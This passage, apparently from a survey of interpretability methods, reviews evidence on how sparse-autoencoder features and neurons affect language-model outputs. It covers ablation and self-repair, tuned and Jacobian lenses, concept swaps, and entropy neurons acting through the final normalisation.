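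Liu and Deng measured much larger effects than Cho and colleagues, which shows how much study design matters. At layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng's median change was 7.1, while Cho and colleagues' average drop was 0.4. At layer 5, the figures were 1.4 and 0.012. The two groups chose different features and tokens, but much of the difference probably comes from testing features at their peak instead of wherever they are active.

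#### How the effect depends on the layer

In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the average drop grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. This fits Cho and colleagues' conclusion that late features act on the output more directly. But their figures for Llama-3.1-8B don't follow this pattern, since the average drop was 1.83 at layer 1, 0.99 at layer 16 and 0.11 at layer 30.

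They also report that removing early features causes 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as removing late ones. Part of that gap must arise because the total covers more layers for early features. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has about 3.

#### How the effect depends on the SAE

Removing the feature for a given token can have different effects in two SAEs trained on the same model. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both a Gemma Scope SAE and a community-trained one have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing the Gemma Scope feature lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38, and removing the other lowered it by 2.72. Each drop measures how much of the "al" information at that layer one SAE captured in a single feature, not how much the model relies on that information overall.

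The effect of removing a feature also depends on how many features the SAE can use at once. Cho and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size that describe each vector with a fixed number of active features. Removing a single-token feature lowered the target's logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100. A plausible reason is that an SAE with more active features can spread the same information across them.

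The study's broadest claim about SAE families is less well supported. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual vector at the same layer and checked the target's rank. A feature "recovers" if that rank is at most twice its earlier value, and they took a high recovery rate as a sign that other features duplicate the missing one. The rate was 96% to 98% for Llama Scope SAEs and 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models.

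For Llama-3.1-8B, however, there is another possible explanation, because its embedding and unembedding matrices are untied. Cho and colleagues chose features that point towards a token's input vector, not its output vector, so removing a feature should hardly change the token's rank at that layer, whether or not other features duplicate it. The control features, which had almost no effect on the targets, "recovered" at least 99.96% of the time in every combination. The Llama features also had by far the largest median effect on the final logits, which is hard to reconcile with calling them redundant.

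#### Alignment with embeddings

Cho and colleagues also measured which way single-token features point, this time choosing features by what activates them. Their write vectors had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of the token that most activates the feature, compared with 0.39 for other features. That token was also at the top of the direct projection for 89% of single-token features, compared with 12% of others. Nearly all the features found this way come from GPT-2 and Gemma, which have tied weights, so the two comparisons measure largely the same thing and don't show that the features predict the next token.

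This complicates the ablations, because in a tied model, subtracting a vector that points towards a token's embedding lowers that token's logit by arithmetic, unless later layers counteract it. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the features with controls aligned as closely as possible with the target. The single-token features still had the larger effect in eight of nine layers. But close matches were scarce, and the median difference in cosine between a feature and its controls was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama. At layer 1 of Llama, the controls produced an average drop of 1.32, against 1.91 for the single-token features, so most of the effect there isn't specific to them.

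### Why removing an important feature may change little

The simplest reason that removing a feature can have little effect is that the feature has duplicates. Liu and Deng describe a dictionary that splits one direction w between two features, which write αw and (1 − α)w. If α is 0.3, removing the first feature removes only 30% of the signal. The SAE's reconstruction error can also contain part of the signal, which ablating any single feature leaves in place.

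An output can also be overdetermined, meaning it has several causes, each sufficient alone. Mueller illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet documented this exact situation in a large language model. Effects in these models usually add up, so removing any one cause still changes the output somewhat.

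Removing a feature can barely change a token's probability even when the features' effects on its logit add up. Suppose "hair" and its only serious competitor would be tied without two features that each raise the logit of "hair" by 5. With both features active, "hair" has a probability of 0.99995, and with one removed it still has 0.993. The odds have fallen by a factor of 148, but the change would hardly be visible on a plot of probabilities. For this reason, ablation studies mostly report logits.

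#### Later components that compensate

Later parts of the model can also respond to the removal in a way that partly restores the output, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the difference between the total change in a logit and the change in the ablated component's own direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

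The table shows an invented case. Each entry is a component's direct contribution to the logit of "hair", with the normalisation scale held fixed.

| Component | Model intact | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Hair" feature | +2.0 | 0 |
| Unrelated earlier components | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Later suppression neuron | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Later attention head | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The feature's direct effect is 2.0, so direct projection predicts that removing it will divide the odds of "hair" by e², or about 7.4. The logit actually falls by only 0.6, which divides the odds by about 1.8. Self-repair is therefore −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70% of the direct effect. Of this, 0.8 comes from the neuron, which now suppresses "hair" less, and 0.6 comes from the head, which now promotes it more.

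McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer after the ablation, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. The responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such responses came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

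Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads rather than whole layers, on general text and in several model families. They also found self-repair, but it was erratic. The model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal. Much of the repair came from a few neurons, which varied from prompt to prompt. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, in a layer of 11,008, made up at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

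#### Is anything being repaired?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already doing the same thing before the ablation. Their evidence comes from changing a signal gradually instead of deleting it. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer when it judges statements true or false. They then shifted the activations of these core neurons step by step from their normal values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

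Let λ be 1 at the normal activation and −1 at the opposite one, so that at 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false. Between those ends, the contribution E of a later component r roughly followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

A component with negative γ is a counterweight. It opposes the core's signal in the intact model and stops opposing it as the signal fades. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved with the core, and 13 showed no clear slope. If a component were a backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat as the signal faded and then jump. But lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

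The suppression neuron in the table fits this description. Its contribution is −0.4 minus 40% of the feature's contribution, so halving the feature's strength would change it to −0.8 without any mechanism that detects or repairs damage.

The scale also shows why ablations can be hard to compare. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting the activation to 2 removes the difference and corresponds to λ = 0, but zero ablation corresponds to λ = −2, well past the false statement's value of λ = −1. For a feature with activations of 3 and 0, zero ablation gives λ = −1, the same as on the false statement. Zero ablation therefore changes λ by a different amount for each unit and each pair of prompts, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

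Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one answer position, and they picked later components whose projected tokens relate to truth or falsity. They also tested GPT-2 Small on a task where it must identify which of two people a sentence refers to. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. This is good evidence that the model isn't detecting damage in these cases, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. All these experiments ablated layers, heads or neurons, not SAE features. But later components read only the residual stream, so they should react the same way to the loss of a feature's write vector.

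If the counterweight account is right, ablation doesn't always understate a feature's effect. In the invented case, the neuron cancels 0.8 of the feature's 2.0 whenever the feature is active, so on ordinary text the feature never raises "hair" by more than a net 1.2. Direct projection overstates this effect, and the drop caused by removal measures it more accurately. But the attention head may promote "hair" only when nothing else has. In that case, removing the feature hides a real contribution, and a researcher would have to disable the head as well to see it.

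### Which result supports which claim

People use "causal" for several different claims about an output feature. Each needs its own experiment and its own control.

| Claim | Supporting result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The feature promotes these tokens | Removing it while holding later layers fixed lowers their logits | Features with an equally large contribution, each scored on its own top tokens |
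| It is sufficient | Adding it where it is inactive makes the tokens likely in fluent text | Random directions and other features, added at the same size |
| It is necessary here | Removing it where it is active stops the model from predicting the tokens | Removal of an equally large contribution from the same text |
| It is specific | Removal lowers these tokens much more than others | Unrelated tokens, and other text on which the feature is active |

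A feature can promote a token without being sufficient or necessary for the model to write it. For example, a feature that adds 0.1 to the logit of "hair" promotes "hair" but seldom decides whether the model writes the word. When two features are duplicates, each can be sufficient, and then neither is necessary. When a later neuron activates only if two features are both active, each feature is necessary but not sufficient. Mueller therefore recommends testing components both by removing them where they are active and by adding them where they are not.

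A feature that fails a necessity test may still be important, so the test needs a follow-up, usually removing the feature together with its likely duplicates. If removing either of two features lowers "hair" by 0.1 but removing both lowers it by 2, each feature was making up for the loss of the other. The control is to remove a group of unrelated features whose combined contribution is just as large, since removing more from the residual stream does more damage whatever the features represent.

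Researchers check specificity least often, though it takes no extra runs of the model. The studies of coherent and single-token features recorded the target token's logit, but neither reported how much the other tokens' logits changed. Centring the logit changes, as for projection scores, removes any shift that all tokens share. Comparing the change for "hair" with the changes for other plausible words in the same position, such as "skin" or "eyes", then shows whether removing the feature affected "hair" in particular or the model's predictions in general.

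## Effects that pass through later layers

The further a feature is from the last layer, the less its direct projection reveals about its effect. *U-Space* (2026) points out that applying the unembedding to an earlier layer treats all the layers in between as the identity, a map that returns its input unchanged. This is a good approximation near the end of the model, because the few remaining layers add little. But over twenty or thirty layers, attention heads and MLPs can cancel a feature's contribution, transform it or copy it to other positions.

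An early feature's projection may therefore show neither how the model uses the feature nor how the feature affects the output. For example, amplifying the "primary" feature makes the model write "school". Other early projections are unreadable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists earlier findings that suggest why: the statistics of whole residual vectors differ more between layers that are further apart, and unembedding these vectors at early layers favours certain tokens.

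The usual fix is to replace the identity with a separate matrix for each layer. This matrix maps vectors from that layer to the last layer, and the unembedding then converts the results into token scores.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer ℓ:

tuned(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A and b until this distribution is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The result is a good early guess at the model's output but a poor guide to what a middle layer contains. For example, if a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a middle layer may represent "spider", but the lens is trained to predict "8" because that is the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language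 Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to give the final answer too early on such prompts and is less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

The same weakness affects write vectors. If two features are always active together but only one makes "hair" more likely, a map fitted to correlations can't separate their effects, and it may assign half of the effect to the feature that has none.

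### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published an alternative in July 2026 that takes its matrix from the model's own derivatives. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual vector after layer ℓ at position t, and let h_L,t′ be the last residual vector at the same position or a later one. Adding a small vector δ to h_ℓ,t changes the last vector by approximately

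Δh_L,t′ ≈ (∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix of derivatives in brackets is the Jacobian. It covers every route through the later layers, including attention from later positions back to t.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the general effect of a vector with the use that the model makes of it in that prompt. To isolate the general effect, the Jacobian lens averages over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

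J_ℓ = E[∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

This gives one square matrix per layer. For a write vector w, the token scores are W_U J_ℓ w, with the normalisation's gains folded into W_U as before. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the gains as a separate matrix. If J_ℓ is the identity, the scores are W_U w, the direct projection.

At the last layer, J_ℓ should be the identity, because changing a final vector changes only itself. Whether the computed matrix is the identity depends on how the code combines positions. In a 128-token prompt, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs with t′ ≥ t have t′ = t, so a plain average over all these pairs gives about 0.016 times the identity. According to *REVEAL* (2026), Anthropic's released code sums over the later positions and averages only over t and the prompts, which gives exactly the identity. At this layer, the factor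 of 0.016 doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it does affect comparisons between raw lens scores and direct projections.

For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 prompts in about 11 hours on an A40 graphics card, and they estimate that 1,000 prompts would take 110 hours. Once the lens is fitted, reading a vector takes a matrix multiplication. Reading only a few features doesn't require computing the matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) multiplies each prompt's Jacobian by a single vector, which takes a small, fixed number of passes.

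### Reading a write vector

In this example, the residual stream has two dimensions. The token "primary" has the unembedding row (1, 0), "school" has the row (0, 1), and a feature has the write vector (1, 0). The later layers always remove 80% of the first coordinate. On half of the prompts, a neuron also adds 1.5 times the original first coordinate to the second. The Jacobian then has these rows:

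neuron on: (0.2, 0) and (1.5, 1)

neuron off: (0.2, 0) and (0, 1)

average: (0.2, 0) and (0.75, 1)

Multiplying each matrix by the write vector gives its first column, and the unembedding rows turn the two entries into scores.

| Method | "primary" | "school" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct projection | 1 | 0 |
| Jacobian, neuron on | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Jacobian, neuron off | 0.2 | 0 |
| Jacobian lens (average) | 0.2 | 0.75 |

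The lens puts "school" first, which describes the feature's effect better than the direct projection does. But the score of 0.75 isn't the effect on any one prompt. If the neuron subtracted 1.5 times the coordinate on the other half of the prompts instead of staying off, the average would be 0, and the lens would show no effect on "school" even though the feature strongly affected it on every prompt. The derivatives also describe only small changes. Amplifying a feature a hundredfold, or removing it, can switch later neurons on or off, so the result can differ from what the derivatives predict.

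In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply averaged Jacobians to the columns of a model's weight matrices, including those of its MLPs. Their derivatives also include the final normalisation, and so account for a column's effect on the normalisation scale. To check the method, they slightly increased single activations in 720 cases from nine models and recorded how the logits changed. The method predicted the sign of the change correctly for 98.0% of logits, but was much less accurate at identifying the tokens at the extremes. On average, only 40.7% of the 32 highest and 32 lowest predicted tokens were among the observed 32 at the same end. This overlap rose from 21.4% in the earliest layers sampled to 67.2% in the latest.

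This check uses the derivative from the prompt itself, not the average over prompts. By definition, a derivative predicts the effect of a small enough change, so the 98.0% result is little evidence that the averaged lens works on new prompts. The low overlap is more informative because it suggests that lists of top tokens for early layers are unreliable even without averaging.

In a separate test, Cui and colleagues used the averaged matrices to edit weights, with factual questions that the models had answered correctly. At the most effective settings, weakening the answer's concept removed the answer in 61 of 66 cases, strengthening a target concept succeeded in 28, and replacing one concept with another succeeded in 23. Removal is the easiest of these tests to pass, since many kinds of damage stop a model from giving the correct answer.

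*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) summarises the lens's output for a direction in two ways. It ranks tokens by score, as with a direct projection, and it approximates the direction as a positively weighted sum of a few lens vectors, where a token's lens vector is its row of W_U J_ℓ. The ranking may consist of five spellings of "school". In the sum, a second spelling would improve the approximation very little, so the other terms can represent different aspects of the feature.

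Both summaries will leave some features unreadable. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE features have write vectors that align with the lens vectors. The rest mostly track grammar and other low-level properties of the text.

### What the lens reads at each depth

Most of the Anthropic experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers renumbered from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the readouts were mostly noise, and the excess kurtosis of the token scores was close to zero, as in a normal distribution. Between about layers 38 and 92, the top tokens often named concepts related to the text, including some that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the readouts switched to the token the model was about to write.

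In one example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of middle layers, and in the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The top token became 21 around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

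The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers, so direct projection is usually good enough for features there. In the middle layers, the logit lens still finds much of the same content, though less reliably.

The noise in the first third may mean that the early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or that they contain such content in a form the lens can't read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides some support for the second explanation. Wang and Reid fitted the lens on 1,000 prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Close to the last layer, the Jacobians from different prompts agree, but across tens of layers they point in different directions and largely cancel in the average. At a distance of 39 layers, the lens's top token matched the model's prediction only 2% of the time.

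The same matrix still preserved the specific concept "Italy" on the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which doesn't contain the word. Wang and Reid conclude that a few directions affect the output in the same way across prompts and so survive the averaging. Because the lens preserves only some directions, an unreadable result for an early feature is weak evidence that the feature has no effect on the output, though a readable one is worth following up. *U-Space* mentions one attempted fix, the R-Lens of Blank and colleagues, which limits the build-up of errors in the backward pass and gives cleaner readings of early layers.

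### Saying a token next, or at some point

A high lens score means that a vector makes the model more likely to output a token at the current position or a later one, because the average includes later positions. In the two-dimensional example, the 0.75 for "school" could come entirely from the current position, or entirely from a position ten tokens later if attention heads carried the information there. The lens score would be the same either way, but the feature would promote "school" as the next token only in the first case.

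One of the Anthropic experiments shows how large the difference can be. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. During the user's message, they added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the residual stream. In most trials the model named the word when it had to say what the thought was, and the vector did not make it write the word earlier in the answer. Arad and colleagues' output score is computed only from the next token after a neutral opening, so it could be near zero for such a feature.

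Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, tried to separate the two kinds of effect in Qwen3-8B. They found that the largest derivatives link a position to itself or a near neighbour, or involve a few positions that exchange influence with many others. They then built one lens from the same-position derivatives alone (t′ = t) and another without them. To test next-token prediction, they counted the consecutive layers, going back from the last, at which the lens ranked the correct next token first. To test for concepts, they counted the layer-position pairs at which an expected intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

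| Derivatives used | Layers with correct next token | Places with expected concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Leaving out the same-position derivatives made both results worse, so the two kinds of effect are not fully separate. The same-position version is still the better choice for an output feature because it measures the effect on the next token and loses little of the remaining effect.

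### Swapping two tokens' coordinates

A readout shows that a vector has a component along some token's lens vector, but the model may not be using that component. To test this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchange the components for two tokens and let the model continue. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors of, say, "spider" and "ant". The swap is

c = V⁺h

h_swapped = h + V(c_reversed − c)

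Applying V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, to h gives the weights of the two lens vectors that best reproduce h, and c_reversed is those two weights swapped. The pseudoinverse is needed because real lens vectors overlap. The part of h outside the plane of the two vectors doesn't change. For example, if the lens vectors were the first two coordinate axes, the vector (3, 0.5, 7) would become (0.5, 3, 7).

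On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps like this put the appropriate new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another test measured whether the same swap worked for several questions. For example, swapping France for China should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Most failures involved concepts only weakly present before the swap.

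Swapping the two concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the two answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. If the concept swap instead inserted the answer directly, because the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Swaps also show that a token can be prominent in the readout without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model passages in one language and swapped that language's name for another. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name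 appeared in the readouts about equally often for every task. A feature's lens scores can therefore suggest an effect, but confirming it requires an intervention on the text in question.

### Objections and replies

#### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication compared the two lenses on GPT-2 Small and Medium by how highly each ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two nearly tied at the remaining layer. Wang and Reid's results suggest that agreement with the final prediction is a poor test of a lens at layers far from the output, as the "Italy" example shows. But the replication also tested predictions of tokens up to five positions ahead, which the Jacobian lens should be good at, and the logit lens did better there too.

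The fitting procedure caused part of the problem. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage, where GPT-2's activations can be extreme, improved the lens's average rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to 400. It still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the original experiments used far larger models. The replication also didn't include swaps or tests for unspoken intermediate concepts, so it doesn't contradict the original results on those. It suggests that direct projection is the better first choice for features in GPT-2.

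#### The invited review

Anthropic invited an outside interpretability researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer accepts the main evidence that middle layers store intermediate results, and the reviewer's team reproduced several findings in Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. But the reviewer considers the lens a rough approximation, more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects its errors to do more harm in interventions than in readouts, because an imprecise vector removes only part of a concept and disturbs other things.

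The review also points out that in the paper's own comparisons, a lens restricted to one position was only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured advantage came from including future tokens. The lens's developers respond that even the restricted version gives visibly better readings of earlier layers, which those measurements may not capture. The review's objection matters a great deal for output features because the restricted version is the one that measures effects on the next token. There is no good evidence yet that it predicts those effects much better than direct projection.

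#### What the average computes

Yan and colleagues give a mathematical account of when averaging derivatives makes sense. If f maps an earlier vector h to the last one, and h follows a normal distribution, then

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. For example, let f(h) = h³ for a single number h. If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the best slope are both 3. If h is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the best slope is 1.

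In Qwen3-8B, the errors from nonlinearity and from departures from a normal distribution both shrink towards the last layer, which may help explain why early readouts fail. Yan and colleagues also found that using only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives raised the number of places with an expected concept from 18.7 to 22.1. The gain was largest on multilingual prompts, with none on multi-step questions. They describe the work as in progress.

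The Jacobian lens and a regression can disagree even when the activations follow a normal distribution. The theorem treats the last vector as a function of one earlier vector, but in a transformer the last vector also depends on the other positions, whose contents are correlated with that earlier vector. The Jacobian holds the other positions fixed, whereas a regression attributes their effects to the earlier vector. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the Jacobian lens has the same weakness as the tuned lens.

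#### One token at a time

The lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has no single vector for "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The concept can appear only as separate "prompt" and "injection" tokens, which a reader has to connect. A feature for a concept with no short name may have a scattered list of tokens even if its effect is consistent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that this limitation caused some of their failed swaps. They propose ways to build vectors for longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* also addresses the problem.

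#### Dependence on the fitting text

For each model, He et al. fitted one Jacobian lens on English web text and another on Chinese web text, then applied both to the same residual vectors from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt at layer 22, and for 64% to 85% of prompts at the three later layers tested. Refitting on different texts in the same language changed the top token for only 1% to 10% of prompts, so chance differences between text samples can't explain the gap. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts.

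Many of these disagreements are differences in wording. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", which means the same. When the top tokens differed, the same sparse component of the unembedding rows contributed most to both tokens' scores in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. In the other cases, the lenses' outputs may differ in more than language.

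These results weaken one of the Anthropic paper's arguments. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues saw English words in the readout while the model processed a Chinese prompt, and took this as evidence that it was partly thinking in English. They also found that swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). But the vectors for a word and its translation may overlap, so swapping the Chinese vectors might have worked just as well. In a multilingual model, the language of a feature's top tokens may reflect the text used to fit the lens. Fitting a second lens on text in another language is a direct way to check.

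## Features that change confidence without choosing a token

Some features change a model's predictions even though their direct projection is close to zero for every token. They act through the final normalisation scale, which direct projection holds fixed.

### The puzzle in GPT-2

Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so a neuron should keep them only if they reduce the model's loss. Gurnee and colleagues therefore examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Neuron 945, in the last layer, had the 15th largest weight norm in the model, but its direct projection varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron. A last-layer neuron can affect only the next-token prediction at its own position, so neuron 945's large weights seemed to have no effect.

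The researchers then fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers as a comparison. As the neuron's activation increased, the normalisation scale rose sharply and the next-token distribution became more spread out, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They compared this to raising the temperature, the number that a program divides all the logits by before sampling a token. Entropy neurons get their name from this effect on the distribution's entropy, or spread.

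### How a longer vector lowers confidence

LayerNorm's divisor s is proportional to the length of the centred residual vector. If that vector has length m and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length n, the new length is √(m² + n²). To double the divisor, the neuron must add a vector √3 (about 1.7) times as long as the original. Entropy neurons therefore need large output weights or large activations.

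In the earlier example with logits of 4 and 2, doubling the divisor lowers the first token's probability from about 0.88 to about 0.73, but that token remains the most likely. The model's loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 if the first token is correct and falls from 2.13 to 1.31 if the second is correct. This drop in confidence therefore reduces the average loss when the first token is correct less than about 81% of the time.

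In models with LayerNorm, the ranking of tokens by logit can change slightly. The constant b, which comes from LayerNorm's bias, isn't divided by s, so it has more influence as the rest of each logit shrinks. RMSNorm models such as Llama have no such constant, so a pure change of scale can't change the ranking.

The effect also depends on what the residual vector already contains. If the vector has a component of 4 along the neuron's direction and a remainder of length 3, its total length is 5. Adding 4 more in the same direction raises the length to about 8.5, but subtracting 4 lowers it to 3 and makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction to neuron 945, with a cosine of −0.886, and increasing its activation lowered the entropy. They also saw cases where increasing the entropy neuron's activation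 lowered the entropy. This could happen when the rest of the residual stream has a component opposite to the neuron's direction.

### The near-null space of the unembedding

An entropy neuron needs a direction in which it can write a long vector without affecting the logits. The singular value decomposition finds such directions by factoring the unembedding matrix:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream. Each has a singular value σ_i, which is the length of the logit vector that W_U produces from it. For a write vector w,

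‖W_U w‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · w)²

The near-null space is the space spanned by the k directions with the smallest singular values. If V₀ holds those k columns, the share of a write vector's length that lies in the space is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

For example, suppose a three-dimensional model's unembedding matrix has singular values 10, 5 and 0.1, and a neuron writes 0.3 along the first singular direction and 4 along the third. With k = 1, ρ is 0.997. The neuron's logit vector has length 3.0, compared with 40 if the neuron's output had the same length but lay entirely along the first direction. Almost all of the 3.0 comes from the 0.3 component, which is outside the near-null space, so a neuron with a high ρ can still affect the logits directly.

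The value of ρ also depends on k. In a model with d dimensions, a random vector has a ρ of about √(k/d). For GPT-2 Small, this is 0.13 when k = 12 and 0.23 when k = 40.

Before decomposing the unembedding matrix, researchers fold in the normalisation's gains and centre the logits. Without centring, a direction that adds the same amount to every logit would have a large singular value even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. In LayerNorm models, one direction has a singular value of exactly zero because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. An entropy neuron that wrote along this direction would have no effect, since it would change neither the logits nor LayerNorm's scale. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) leaves this direction out, which gives 2,047 singular directions for Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions.

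### The founding study

In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues linked entropy neurons to the near-null space of the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768. This is surprising because the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257, so it could use all 768. The researchers picked six last-layer neurons with large weights and little variation in their direct projections, and found that all six wrote almost entirely into the directions after the drop.

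Dropout may help to create this space. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower singular values in its unembedding than a version trained without it, and the gap was largest for about the ten smallest values. Dropout favors storing information redundantly, which could make the rows of the unembedding depend more on one another.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text and compared the total effect on the loss (TE) with the direct effect (DE), for which they froze the normalisation scale. The share of the effect that depends on the scale is

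1 − DE/TE

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.05 when the normalization scale can vary (the total effect) and by 0.01 when it is frozen (the direct effect), the scale accounts for 80% of the total effect. The two effects differed greatly for the six entropy neurons but not significantly for 100 random ones. For some of the entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

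The small direct effects were expected, because the researchers had chosen neurons with weak projections. The large total effects are more informative. They contradict some earlier researchers' guess that such neurons only add a constant to the residual stream, since mean ablation would leave that constant in place and change nothing. The experiment also shows that these neurons' activations vary enough on ordinary text to affect the model's output, which fixing the activations by hand could not show. The random neurons used as a control mostly write shorter vectors, so a stricter control would have used neurons with equally large weights outside the near-null space.

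Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The final normalization scale accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is correct and prevents some large losses when a confident prediction is wrong. In one text, the model incorrectly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high probability, and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. The neuron is also active on repeated text, where the model becomes very confident. When researchers repeated a 100-token passage and capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%.

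### Removing the normalisation

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism in another way. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant, one normalisation step at a time. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant divisors.

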